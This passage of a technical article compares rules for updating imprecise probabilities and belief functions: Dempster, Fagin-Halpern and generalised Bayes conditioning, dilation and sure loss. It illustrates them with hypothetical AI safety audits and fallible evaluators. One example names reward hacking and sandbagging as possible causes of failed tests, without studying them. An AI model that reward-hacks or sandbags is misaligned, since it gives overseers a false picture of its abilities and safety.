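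Augustin and Schollmeyer describe Cattaneo's 2014 compromise between the two methods. It keeps only the probability functions that give the event at least α times its highest possible probability, so p(E) ≥ α × Pl(E), for some chosen α between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0 gives the generalised Bayes rule, and setting it to 1 gives Dempster conditioning. In the audit, p("X is clean") is (1 + δ)/3 and its highest value is 2/3, so the compromise keeps values of δ that are at least 2α − 1.

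| α | Values of δ kept | Interval for "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 to 1 | [0, 0.5] |
| 0.75 | 0.5 to 1 | [0.333, 0.5] |
| 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | [0.444, 0.5] |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Unlike the generalised Bayes rule, the compromise can learn from a vacuous starting point, but it still leads to the contradiction in the audit. With α = 0.9, using it after "X is clean" means assuming that the auditor names X for at least 80% of sound models, and using it after "Y is clean" means assuming that the auditor names Y for at least 80% of them. The auditor's single statement gives the regulator no basis for choosing α.

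### When the bounds leave something out

Fagin-Halpern conditioning gives the correct limits for the credal set defined by a belief function. That set may be larger than the one the analyst started with, because a belief function records only lower and upper bounds. In Fagin and Halpern's example, the belief function omits the fact that two answers are equally likely.

To see the damage, let a be reward hacking, b sandbagging and c a bug in the test. Records show that reward hacking and sandbagging cause failed tests equally often, and that each accounts for between a quarter and a half of the failures. An engineer then rules out a bug. Reward hacking and sandbagging are the only explanations left, and since they are equally common, each should have a probability of 1/2. The belief function gives a different answer:

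Bel(a | {a, b}) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3

Pl(a | {a, b}) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

The interval [1/3, 2/3] includes cases in which reward hacking is twice as common as sandbagging, which the records rule out. Applying the generalised Bayes rule to the original credal set gives exactly 1/2, so the analyst lost precision by summarising that set as a belief function.

Dempster conditioning does better here. The belief function puts 1/4 on each of {a}, {b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. Once the engineer rules out c, Dempster conditioning correctly gives a and b 1/2 each. This is the only probability function within the bounds that makes {a, b} certain, and it happens to belong to the original credal set. In the urn and the audit, the analyst has no comparable reason to trust the function that Dempster conditioning selects.

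Fagin and Halpern recommend using belief functions with care for this reason. They also note that two bounds are easier to compute with than a whole set of probability functions, so the summary may still be worth using despite what it loses. An analyst can check whether the evidence includes any relation between probabilities, such as an equality or a ratio, since the bounds alone may not preserve it.

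### Learning the same facts in a different order

Even if the original belief function captures everything the analyst knows, information can disappear during an update. Suppose an incident has four possible causes, a, b, c and d, with these masses:

m({a}) = 0.2, m({c}) = 0.2, m({b, d}) = 0.4, m({c, d}) = 0.2

An engineer first rules out d, so the analyst learns {a, b, c}. Fagin-Halpern conditioning gives a belief of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2 in a, and a plausibility of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5 for b. The engineer then rules out c as well, so the analyst learns {a, b}. The belief in a becomes 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 2/7, or about 0.286.

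In the reverse order, the analyst learns {a, b} first. The belief in a is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. Learning {a, b, c} afterwards doesn't change this belief, because {a, b} already implies {a, b, c}. The analyst knows the same facts in both cases but ends up with different beliefs.

| What the analyst learns | Fagin-Halpern interval for a | Dempster interval for a |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c}, then {a, b} | [2/7, 1] | exactly 1/3 |
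| {a, b}, then {a, b, c} | [1/3, 1] | exactly 1/3 |

The correct lower limit is 1/3. In the original credal set, a always has a probability of 0.2 and b has at most 0.4, so b is never more than twice as likely as a. The first update does not preserve this bound. After the update, a reaches its lowest value of 0.2 only if the mass on {c, d} belongs to c, while b reaches its highest value of 0.5 only if that mass belongs to d. No single function in the original set produces both values. But the new belief function records the two limits separately, so its credal set includes a function with a at 0.2 and b at 0.5, which makes b two and a half times as likely as a.

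Jaffray (1992), in *Bayesian updating and belief functions*, identified this as a general difficulty. After conditioning, the lower bounds still form a belief function, but except under stringent extra conditions, they no longer determine the set of conditional probabilities they came from. This can only add functions to the credal set, so the interval after several updates may be too wide but will never exclude a value that the original evidence allows.

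Dempster conditioning commutes, meaning the order of the events makes no difference. Intersecting a set with {a, b, c} and then with {a, b} is the same as intersecting it with both at once. The generalised Bayes rule also commutes when the analyst keeps the full set of conditional probabilities after each step. Grove and Halpern (2009), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, call this property an assumption of "no forgetting", since the first piece of news must still apply in full when the second arrives.

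Grove and Halpern also asked whether conditioning every function in a credal set is the only way to update it that meets reasonable requirements. For a single probability function, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had shown that only Bayes' rule meets two requirements: the event learned must receive a probability of 1, and the result must not depend on irrelevant details of the problem's description. For sets of functions, Grove and Halpern list seven updating rules that meet both requirements. One of them, like Dempster conditioning, keeps only the functions that make the event most likely.

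They needed seven requirements to single out the generalised Bayes rule, including that order should not matter and that the result for a set should follow from the results for its members. They find this list less compelling than van Fraassen's shorter one, and they think it plausible that other rules suit some situations. So the case for conditioning every function rests more on examples such as the urn and the audit than on a proof that no other rule is rational.

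An analyst who uses Fagin-Halpern conditioning can avoid the problem of order by keeping the original masses and a list of every event learned since. After each new event, the analyst conditions the original belief function once, on the intersection of all the events. In the incident above, the intersection of {a, b, c} and {a, b} is {a, b}, so the belief in a is 1/3 in either order. This doesn't help if the original belief function had already lost information, such as the equality between reward hacking and sandbagging. The analyst then has to keep the credal set itself.

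## The same disagreement under both rules

Dempster's rule combined the findings of A and B into an interval of [0.615, 0.769] for "safe". Neither finding is an event, so Fagin and Halpern's rule can't use them directly. But we know for certain that A passed the model and B failed it, so the pair of reports is an event. If we describe how each evaluator reaches a verdict, we can condition on that event with either rule. Whether we should depends on what the 0.8 and the 0.6 mean.

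### Belief as evidence and belief as probability

*Two Views of Belief* (Halpern and Fagin, 1990) distinguishes two meanings of a belief function. It can be a generalised probability, which describes how likely something is, or represent evidence, which describes how an opinion should change. Used as evidence, a belief function maps probability functions to probability functions. Two people who start with different opinions about a model can therefore apply the same evidence and end up with different probabilities.

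On this account, someone who learns of an event should update a generalised probability and use Dempster's rule only to combine evidence. Halpern and Fagin blame many published problems with belief functions on confusing updating with combining. Kennes (2013), in *Evidential Reasoning in a Categorial Perspective*, quotes their conclusion that "updating and combining are different processes" and shows that they are easy to confuse because, in Dempster's theory, an opinion and the evidence that changes it are the same kind of mathematical object.

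Suppose one audit finds that at least 80% of a developer's models are safe, and another finds that the share is between 70% and 90%. Both audits describe the same share, so it must lie between 80% and 90%. But Dempster's rule combines the intervals [0.8, 1] and [0.7, 0.9] into [0.935, 0.978], which is entirely above the second audit's upper limit of 0.9. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) explains the error. Dempster's rule requires distinct pieces of evidence, and two constraints on one underlying probability function are not distinct. The correct method is to keep only the functions that satisfy both constraints.

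If A's and B's numbers were bounds on the same probability, no probability function would satisfy both, and at least one evaluator would be wrong. But 0.8 and 0.6 are compatible if they are the probabilities that each evaluation was sound.

### Revising and focusing

As the urn and election examples showed, revising an opinion can require a different rule from focusing on a subset of cases. Smets (2013), in *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions*, credits Dubois and Prade with an illustration of the difference. In one case, someone tosses a die and a reliable witness says the result is even, so the probability of a six needs revising. In the other, someone tosses a hundred dice and then decides to look only at those showing even numbers. They have received no new information and want to know what proportion of those dice show a six. Bayes' rule handles both cases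 the same way, so the distinction rarely matters in ordinary probability theory.

It does matter for belief functions. In an example that Gong and Meng take from the statistician Andrew Gelman, a boxer fights a wrestler, and nobody knows anything about who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events later says that the results matched, meaning that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won or it landed tails and the wrestler won. If the witness merely noticed a coincidence, the chance that the boxer won is still anywhere from 0 to 1, which is the Fagin-Halpern answer. If the witness means that the coin decided the fight, the chance is 1/2, which is the Dempster answer.

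These labels do not determine which rule to use for A and B. One model with two reports resembles the single die, which suggests revision. But the reports also resemble the coincidence, because nothing required A to pass the model and B to fail it. A regulator could answer the focusing question directly by counting how many of the models that A passed and B failed were safe.

Revision is harder when the new information is uncertain. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule in which new evidence fixes the probabilities of some statements and the old opinion supplies the rest. Dubois and Prade's version for belief functions conditions the old finding on each set that the new finding supports, then averages the results, weighted by the new masses. If B's report is the new one, A's finding affects the result only through the 0.4 that B assigns to the whole frame. The resulting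 masses are 0.32 on "safe", 0.6 on "unsafe" and 0.08 on the whole frame.

| Method | B's report is new | A's report is new |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and Prade's version of Jeffrey's rule | [0.32, 0.40] | [0.80, 0.88] |
| Smets's version | [0, 0.40] | [0.80, 1] |
| Dempster's rule | [0.615, 0.769] | [0.615, 0.769] |

Smets's version is stricter because the revised belief must match the new evidence on every statement that evidence covers. When there are only two possible answers, the new evidence completely replaces the old finding. Giving priority to the latest report makes sense if an evaluator is correcting an earlier mistake, but not if two separate evaluators' reports happened to arrive in a particular order.

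### A model of two fallible evaluators

To compare the rules fairly, we can model both reports as the output of one process. A is reliable with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6, independently. A reliable evaluator reports the truth, and an unreliable one may say anything. The frame now has eight possible answers, because the model can be safe or unsafe and each evaluator can pass or fail it.

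| Who is reliable | Mass | What can happen | What remains if A passes and B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.48 | Both verdicts are correct | Nothing |
| Only A | 0.32 | A is correct, B says anything | Safe |
| Only B | 0.12 | B is correct, A says anything | Unsafe |
| Neither | 0.08 | Anything | Safe or unsafe |

Dempster conditioning deletes the first row and rescales the others, which again gives "safe" the interval [0.615, 0.769]. Combining the two findings therefore gives the same result as conditioning on the two reports.

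Fagin-Halpern conditioning fails at the first step because it requires a positive belief in the event that A passes the model and B fails it. That belief is 0, since no row of the table guarantees this outcome. Even if neither A nor B is reliable, they might both pass the model.

Gong and Meng's extension of the rule to such cases still gives an interval for "safe". The belief in "safe, with these reports" is 0, and the plausibility of "unsafe, with these reports" is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, so the lower limit is 0 / (0 + 0.20) = 0. The upper limit is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0) = 1. The interval is therefore [0, 1], as it was before either evaluator reported. The probability that A is reliable, which started at exactly 0.8, also becomes [0, 1].

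Dubois and Prade call such a result "oblivion rather than learning". It occurs whenever the belief function supports neither the event together with the statement nor the event together with the statement's opposite. They consider Dempster conditioning more useful, and they argue that a belief function can measure certainty without representing bounds on an unknown probability.

Smets describes the disagreement in terms that closely fit this model. A strict Bayesian holds that a single probability function covers both the evaluators' reliability and the AI model's safety. Because only the reliability part is known, the Bayesian concludes that we can calculate only lower and upper limits on the probabilities, and that Dempster conditioning is unjustified. Smets replies that nobody has to accept that such a function exists.

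That reply is easier to accept for a single piece of testimony than for evaluators who test hundreds of models. With enough models, a definite share of those that A passed and B failed were safe. The reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 do not determine that share, and the interval [0, 1] correctly reflects this.

### What it takes to narrow the interval

The missing information is how often models are safe and what evaluators report when they are unreliable. Suppose A and B test 2,000 models, of which 1,000 are safe. The table shows the expected number of models that A passes and B fails under different assumptions about what unreliable evaluators report.

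| Share of models an unreliable A passes | Share of models an unreliable B fails | Safe models | Unsafe models | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 160 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 75% | 255 | 45 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 180 | 80 | 0.692 |
| 75% | 25% | 95 | 105 | 0.475 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 60 | 0 |

In the first row, A fails every model when it is unreliable, perhaps because its grading script counts a crash as a failure. If A passes a model, its evaluation must have worked, so the model is safe. In the last row, B passes every model when it is unreliable, perhaps because its prompts never trigger the dangerous behavior. If B fails a model, its evaluation must have worked, so the model is unsafe. In every row, half of all models are safe, so a prior of 1/2 alone leaves the interval at [0, 1].

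Let x be the chance that an unreliable A passes a model and y the chance that an unreliable B fails one. A safe model passes A's evaluation with probability 0.8 + 0.2x and fails B's with probability 0.4y. For an unsafe model, these probabilities are 0.2x and 0.6 + 0.4y. If the two evaluations err independently, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of "safe" = prior odds × (0.8 + 0.2x) / (0.2x) × 0.4y / (0.6 + 0.4y)

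The first fraction measures how strong A's pass is as evidence, and the second does the same for B's failure. The pass is stronger evidence when x is small, and the failure is stronger when y is small.

Now suppose the prior is 1/2 and both x and y are between 0.25 and 0.75. The reports have positive probability under every function in this credal set, so the generalised Bayes rule applies without any extension. The interval for "safe" is [0.475, 0.85], with the lower end at x = 0.75 and y = 0.25 and the upper end at x = 0.25 and y = 0.75. These limits on x and y would not help without a prior, because the prior odds could be anything.

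| Assumptions | Interval for "safe" |
|---|---|
| Reliabilities only | [0, 1] |
| Prior of 1/2 | [0, 1] |
| x and y between 0.25 and 0.75, no prior | [0, 1] |
| Prior of 1/2, x and y between 0.25 and 0.75 | [0.475, 0.85] |
| Prior of 1/2, x and y between 0.4 and 0.6 | [0.617, 0.759] |
| Prior of 1/2, x and y both 1/2 | 0.692 |

The calculation also assumes that an unreliable evaluator behaves the same way with safe and unsafe models. If x and y can each differ between safe and unsafe models, still within 0.25 to 0.75, the interval in the fourth row widens to [0.386, 0.891]. At the lower limit, an unreliable A passes 75% of unsafe models and only 25% of safe ones, which is worse than guessing.

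### Why the pignistic probability matches Bayes' rule

The last figure in the table, 0.692, is exactly the pignistic probability that Dempster's rule gave for A and B. This holds for any two opposing findings. Let A put a mass of r on "safe" and B a mass of t on "unsafe", with the rest of each on the whole frame. Before rescaling, Dempster's rule puts r(1 − t) on "safe", t(1 − r) on "unsafe" and (1 − r)(1 − t) on the whole frame. The pignistic probability adds half of the last product to each answer:

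safe: r(1 − t) + (1 − r)(1 − t)/2 = (1 + r)(1 − t)/2

unsafe: t(1 − r) + (1 − r)(1 − t)/2 = (1 − r)(1 + t)/2

The odds of "safe" to "unsafe" are therefore (1 + r)(1 − t) to (1 − r)(1 + t). Rescaling would divide both numbers by the same amount, so it wouldn't change the odds.

The Bayesian calculation assumes that an unreliable evaluator decides by tossing a fair coin. A safe model then passes A's evaluation with probability r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2, and an unsafe one does with probability (1 − r)/2. A safe model fails B's evaluation with probability (1 − t)/2, and an unsafe one with probability (1 + t)/2. With a prior of 1/2, the odds that the model is safe are again (1 + r)(1 − t) to (1 − r)(1 + t). With r = 0.8 and t = 0.6, they are 1.8 × 0.4 to 0.2 × 1.6, or 2.25 to 1.

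Treating each finding separately gives the same odds. A's pignistic probability for "safe" is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and B's is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds gives 9 to 4. Tammet and colleagues show that multiplying odds is correct when two sources report accurate probabilities based on independent evidence and a shared prior of 1/2. With any other prior, multiplying the odds counts the prior twice.

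The match extends beyond the single number. In each of the three cases that Dempster's rule keeps, producing the reports requires exactly two things to turn out a particular way, each with probability 1/2.

| Who is reliable | Initial probability | What else must happen | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.32 | The model is safe and B's coin says "fail" | 0.08 |
| Only B | 0.12 | The model is unsafe and A's coin says "pass" | 0.03 |
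| Neither | 0.08 | A's coin says "pass" and B's says "fail" | 0.02 |

All three probabilities shrink to a quarter of their original size, so their proportions do not change. Dividing them by their total of 0.13 gives 0.615, 0.231 and 0.154, the masses from Dempster's rule.

Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule no longer match when the evaluators agree. Suppose both pass the model, each with a mass of 0.8. If both are reliable, they will agree on a pass whenever the model is safe, so Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of that case by a half. It multiplies the other cases by a quarter. The agreement therefore counts as evidence that both evaluators are reliable, and the probability of "safe" rises to 0.988. Dempster's rule makes no such adjustment and gives a pignistic probability of 0.98. The remaining probability that the model is unsafe is 0.012 under Bayes' rule and 0.02 under Dempster's.

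### The assumptions behind Dempster's interval

In this setup, Dempster conditioning keeps only the probability functions in which an unreliable A always passes the AI model and an unreliable B always fails it. In these functions, the AI model is also safe whenever only A is reliable and unsafe whenever only B is reliable. Taken literally, this is absurd, because a model's safety cannot depend on which evaluator ran a sound test.

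A more believable process gives the same masses. Suppose a share π of all models is safe. The probabilities of the three surviving cases are then:

- only A reliable: 0.32 × π × y
- only B reliable: 0.12 × (1 − π) × x
- neither reliable: 0.08 × x × y

These stay in the proportions 0.32 to 0.12 to 0.08 if x = π and y = 1 − π, where π is the share of models that are safe. An unreliable evaluator then passes that same share of models, but without regard to which ones are safe. The probability of "safe" becomes 0.615 + 0.154π, which covers Dempster's whole interval, from 0.615 to 0.769, as π goes from 0 to 1. If 10% of models are safe, the probability is 0.631.

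Under this condition, reliable and unreliable evaluations pass the same share of models, so a pass on its own leaves the probability that A is reliable at 0.8. A belief function treats A's finding this way from the start. Laskey's objection, that a verdict can cast doubt on the evaluation that produced it, applies whenever x differs from π. In the earlier example, with 10% of models safe and x and y both 1/2, precise conditioning on both reports gave 0.2 instead of 0.631.

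Supplying a prior as a third source replaces one assumption with another. If a regulator combines the two findings with a mass of 0.5 on "safe" and 0.5 on "unsafe", Dempster's rule gives 0.667. Bayes' rule gives the same answer with a prior of 0.5 if an unreliable A passes every model and an unreliable B fails every model. Splitting the uncommitted mass evenly at the end gives 0.692, so it isn't equivalent to starting from even odds. With a prior of 0.1, Dempster's rule gives 0.18, so it does respond to a low base rate if someone provides one.

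Faults in AI evaluations may well favor one verdict. If the usual fault is that prompts are too weak to draw out dangerous behavior, unsound tests will pass most models. Suppose an unsound evaluation from either evaluator passes 90% of models, so x = 0.9 and y = 0.1. With a prior of 1/2, the probability that the model is safe drops to 0.254. B's fail verdict now outweighs A's pass, even though A is still more likely than B to be reliable before anyone sees the verdicts.

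Evaluators could estimate this pass rate from past evaluations that later proved unsound. If they find 12, and 9 of these had passed the model, the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives a rate between 9/14 (0.643) and 11/14 (0.786). If the rate is the same for both evaluators and the prior is 1/2, the generalised Bayes rule gives an interval of [0.432, 0.581] for "safe", which is entirely below Dempster's lower limit of 0.615.

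## Updates that widen every interval or guarantee a loss

A regulator usually knows the possible results of a test before running it, and can therefore check an updating rule in advance by calculating the interval it would give after each result. Sometimes every result changes the interval in the same way. That looks irrational, because the regulator could have predicted the change without running the test.

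Gong and Meng define three such patterns. Let L(X) and U(X) be the lower and upper limits for a statement X before the test, and let L(X | E) and U(X | E) be the limits after a result E. Each condition must hold for every possible result E:

- Dilation: L(X | E) < L(X) and U(X | E) > U(X)
- Contraction: L(X | E) > L(X) and U(X | E) < U(X)
- Sure loss: L(X | E) > U(X) for every E, or U(X | E) < L(X) for every E

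Whatever the test shows, dilation widens the interval at both ends, contraction narrows it at both ends, and sure loss moves it entirely above or entirely below its old range, in the same direction for every result. Weaker versions of dilation and contraction let one end stay where it was.

A single probability function can't do any of this, because its starting value is the average of its values after each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result. For the analyst who began at 0.5, that average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5. If both results had raised the value above 0.5, the average would have been above 0.5 too.

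In the boxer and wrestler example, Dempster conditioning contracts the boxer's chance of winning from [0, 1] to 1/2 whether the witness says the two results matched or differed. Gong and Meng ask why an analyst who can rule out values after any possible report did not rule them out beforehand. Fagin-Halpern conditioning avoids this contraction but dilates the probability that the fair coin landed heads from 1/2 to [0, 1] after either report.

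### A test of unknown relevance

Suppose long experience shows that, among models of a certain kind, 90% are safe and half pass a new test, but nobody knows how passing relates to safety. Before the test, the probability that a model is safe is exactly 0.9.

Let j be the probability that a model is safe and passes. It is at most 0.5, the probability of a pass. It is at least 0.4, because unsafe models can account for at most 0.1 of the 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives:

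p(safe | pass) = j / 0.5, which lies between 0.8 and 1

p(safe | fail) = (0.9 − j) / 0.5, which also lies between 0.8 and 1

The interval becomes [0.8, 1] whether the model passes or fails. We can derive these limits by counting 1,000 models, of which 900 are safe and 500 pass.

| Unsafe models that pass, out of 100 | Share safe among passes | Share safe among failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
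| 75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The intervals after a pass and after a failure are the same, but their lower limits come from opposite assumptions. The share of safe models is 0.8 among passes only if every unsafe model passes, and 0.8 among failures only if every unsafe model fails. Gong and Meng warn that in the three prisoners puzzle it is a fallacy to treat every pair of values inside the two intervals as possible. The same is true here, because the two shares always average 0.9.

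No belief function represents this credal set. The lower limit for "safe or passes" is 0.9, reached when every model that passes is safe, but a belief function would require at least 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1. The dilation therefore comes from applying the generalised Bayes rule to the credal set itself. Keeping only the probability functions that make the result most likely, as Dempster conditioning does, would not prevent the dilation, because every function in the set gives a pass a probability of 0.5 and none would be excluded.

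### A guaranteed loss in the audit

In the audit based on the three prisoners, Dempster conditioning raises the probability that the model is sound from 1/3 to 1/2, whichever area the auditor reports as clean. A regulator who bets according to these probabilities will lose money.

Before the report, the probability that the model is not sound is 2/3, so the regulator is willing to pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if the model is not sound. After the report, the probability that the model is sound is 1/2, so the regulator is also willing to pay 0.45 for a bet that returns 1 if it is sound. The regulator has now paid 1.05 for the two bets. Exactly one of them wins and returns 1, so the regulator loses 0.05 whether or not the model is sound.

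The geometric rule causes a loss by moving the probability of "sound" in the opposite direction, from 1/3 to 0 after either report. A regulator who used it might pay 0.30 for a bet on "sound" before the report and 0.95 for a bet on "not sound" afterward, spending 1.25 in total for a certain return of 1.

Fagin-Halpern conditioning gives "sound" the interval [0, 1/2] after either report. A cautious bettor buys a bet only when its price is below the lower limit, which is now 0, so the regulator declines to pay 0.45 and avoids the loss.

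Regulators' spending can have the same structure as these bets. An agency might pay for safeguards that are useful only if a model is flawed, then pay after the audit for a deployment that is useful only if the model is sound. Each expense can look worthwhile when the agency approves it, even if together they cost more than they can return.

Gong and Meng also prove that Simpson's paradox, in which one option is better in every subgroup but worse overall, is a form of sure loss. The paradox can arise when an evaluator compares how often two models respond safely but the models face different mixtures of easy and hard prompts.

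| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Share of easy prompts in the test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 95% | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| Model N | 90% | 50% | 80% | 82% |

Someone who relies on the overall rates prefers to bet on N, but switches to M after learning whether the next prompt is easy or hard, whichever it is. The mistake is comparing averages that weight easy and hard prompts differently. If both tests had contained equal numbers of each, M would have scored 77.5% and N 70%. Every number here is precise, so an evaluator can make this mistake without using belief functions or credal sets.

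### What each rule must give up

Gong and Meng prove that the generalised Bayes rule never causes sure loss or contraction. Some probability function in the credal set gives X its lowest starting probability. That probability is an average of the probabilities the function gives X after each result, so at least one of them is no higher than the starting one. The rule keeps this function, so the lower limit can't rise after every result. By the same argument, the upper limit can't fall after every result.

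Dempster conditioning escapes this argument because, as in the audit, it can discard different functions after different results.

The generalised Bayes rule is the most prone to dilation because it keeps every function. Its interval always contains the intervals from Dempster conditioning and the geometric rule, so it dilates whenever either of them does. Gong and Meng illustrate this with an invented poll before the 2016 US election. Of the people surveyed, 40% give both their preferred candidate and their party, 20% only the party, 20% only the candidate and 20% neither. The answers are evenly split. The table shows the interval for a person's support for Clinton, which is the same whichever party the person names.

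| Rule | Interval for Clinton |
|---|---|
| Before learning the party | [0.300, 0.700] |
| Fagin-Halpern conditioning | [0.167, 0.833] |
| Dempster conditioning | [0.286, 0.714] |
| Geometric rule | [0.333, 0.667] |

Dempster conditioning can therefore dilate an interval too, although much less in this case. The geometric rule must then contract the interval, because Gong and Meng prove that if either of these rules dilates an interval for a test with two possible results, the other contracts it.

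The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "belief inertia" for the generalised Bayes rule's inability to change a vacuous prior, and notes that this did not trouble Walley. He thought complete ignorance was too trivial a state to be useful in practice, and that priors close to vacuous could still lead to reasonable conclusions.

A calculation supports Walley. Suppose a model takes several independent tests, and 90% of safe models pass each test, compared with 30% of unsafe models. Each pass triples the odds that the model is safe.

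| Starting interval for "safe" | Lower limit after 5 passes | Lower limit after 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 0 | 0 |
| [0.001, 0.999] | 0.196 | 0.983 |
| [0.01, 0.99] | 0.711 | 0.998 |
| [0.1, 0.9] | 0.964 | 0.9998 |

After ten passes, the choice among the last three starting intervals hardly matters. After five, it decides whether the model looks acceptable.

Gong and Meng observe that none of the three rules both avoids sure loss and learns from complete ignorance, though both seem like basic requirements. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, also requires rational opinions to avoid sure loss and respond to evidence, but argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise opinions.

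### White's coin

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue against imprecise probabilities altogether. In his example, someone takes a fair coin and a statement X that you know nothing about. They write whichever of X and its opposite is true on the heads side, and the false one on the tails side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin lands with X facing up, and you have to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

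Before the toss, the probability of heads was 1/2. Once you see X, the coin has landed heads if and only if X is true, so the probability of heads equals your probability for X, which is the whole interval [0, 1]. Seeing the opposite of X would also have given [0, 1].

White objects that seeing a statement you know nothing about seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed. White also objects that the result seems to violate van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, under which your present opinion should match what you expect to think later. You know you will soon assign [0, 1] to heads, so you should apparently do so now, even though you know the coin is fair. By the same reasoning, the regulator in the test example should replace the well-supported 0.9 with [0.8, 1] before running the test.

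The philosopher James Joyce replied in 2011 that the evidence only looks irrelevant. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, quote him as saying that "there is no justification for treating the events as independent". The encyclopedia explains this by picturing a credal set as a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. A member who gives X a probability of 0.9 should move to 0.9 for heads when X appears. Only a member who gives X exactly 1/2 should stay at 1/2. Someone who insists on 1/2 is therefore treating X as fifty-fifty despite knowing nothing about it.

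The committee model also offers an answer to the argument from Reflection. The member who moves to 0.9 if X appears would move to 0.1 if its opposite appeared. These average to 1/2, so every member satisfies the principle even though the committee's interval is [0, 1] in both cases. On this view, the interval is an incomplete summary of the committee's opinion. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account can still lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Reflection. Defenders of imprecise opinions would then have to either give a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept a precise probability in White's case.

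Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each partly right. They agree with Joyce that the two events are dependent, but maintain that a consistent model can treat the announcement as irrelevant to the probability of heads. They support this with a betting game. You toss a fair coin, an opponent tosses a coin of unknown bias, and you learn only whether the results match. If they match, you bet one euro on how your coin landed. If you always guess heads, an opponent who knows this can profit by choosing a coin that favors tails. If you choose your guess by tossing another fair coin, you break even on average, whatever the bias of the opponent's coin.

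This shows that random guessing is a safe strategy, but it is weak evidence that the probability of heads is still 1/2, because random guessing breaks even in any such game with even stakes. Pedersen and Wheeler admit that it would also break even in another of their examples, in which someone arranges the second coin to match the first or differ from it, and they accept that dilation is reasonable in that example.

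### What the wider interval reports

Pedersen and Wheeler's more useful point, which draws on Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), is that dilation requires possible dependence. When an interval dilates, its new lower limit comes from functions in which the result counts against the statement, and its new upper limit comes from functions in which the result counts in favor. If the result is independent of the statement in every function, dilation is impossible. *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) refuted Pedersen and Wheeler's attempts to state exactly when dilation occurs, but Seidenfeld and Wasserman's finding does not depend on those attempts.

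Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation improper if the credal set omits something the analyst knows about how the events are related. The analyst can check this in the test example by adding knowledge about the test and recalculating both intervals.

| What the regulator knows about the test | "Safe" after a pass | "Safe" after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | [0.8, 1] | [0.8, 1] |
| Passing is independent of safety | 0.9 | 0.9 |
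| Safe models are at least as likely to pass as unsafe ones | [0.9, 1] | [0.8, 0.9] |
| At most 20% of unsafe models pass | [0.96, 1] | [0.8, 0.84] |

The dilation occurs only in the first row. Knowing that a pass does not count against safety is enough to remove it. Most evaluators would claim to know at least this about their own tests, so a regulator who reports [0.8, 1] after either result has probably left out relevant information. If the regulator really doesn't know whether a pass counts for or against safety, [0.8, 1] is correct, and reporting 0.9 for the models that passed would assume knowledge the regulator doesn't have.

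The uncertainty was already there before the test. The probability that the test gives the right verdict, by passing a safe model or failing an unsafe one, ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. After a pass, "the verdict is right" and "the model is safe" mean the same thing, so the probability that the model is safe has an interval of the same width, 0.2. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* makes the related, more general point that dilation is independent of opinions moving apart as evidence arrives (the opposite of merging), because the two involve different measures of uncertainty.

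Gong and Meng's paper gives a clinical trial example in which the wider interval seems natural. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, each receive a different treatment, assigned at random. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta improves more is 1/2. Once the assignment is known, that probability depends on which treatment is better, which nobody knows. The symmetry no longer applies, so [0, 1] is a reasonable answer.

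Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines two ways to avoid dilation: changing the updating rule or restricting the credal sets that count as reasonable. Both have drawbacks. Dempster conditioning, one alternative rule, leads to a sure loss in the audit and doesn't narrow the interval in the test example. Restricting the credal set works in the lower rows of the table, but only because each row adds a fact about the test, and the restriction is a guess without evidence for that fact.

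*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing (2021)* proposes adding further levels of confidence above the credal set. Intervals can still dilate at the lower levels, but the highest level yields ordinary confidences that effectively do not. This finding rests partly on a conjecture. In the test example, spreading confidence evenly over j from 0.4 to 0.5 would give an average of 0.9 after either test result, which is the original number. However, this would treat helpful and misleading tests as equally likely, and the regulator has no evidence for that assumption either.

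How much dilation matters also depends on what the interval is for. Gong and Meng consider it troubling if the interval estimates a true probability, since the point of collecting data is to narrow an estimate. If the limits are prices for bets, a wider interval only means declining more bets, whereas a sure loss is unacceptable. A regulator who can't postpone a decision can't decline as a bettor can. If approval requires a probability of at least 0.85, the model qualifies at 0.9 before the test, but either result widens the interval to [0.8, 1] and leaves the decision open. Running the test on models already known to be unsafe would narrow the interval by showing how many of them pass.

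## Evaluators who share evidence, and how the rules perform in tests

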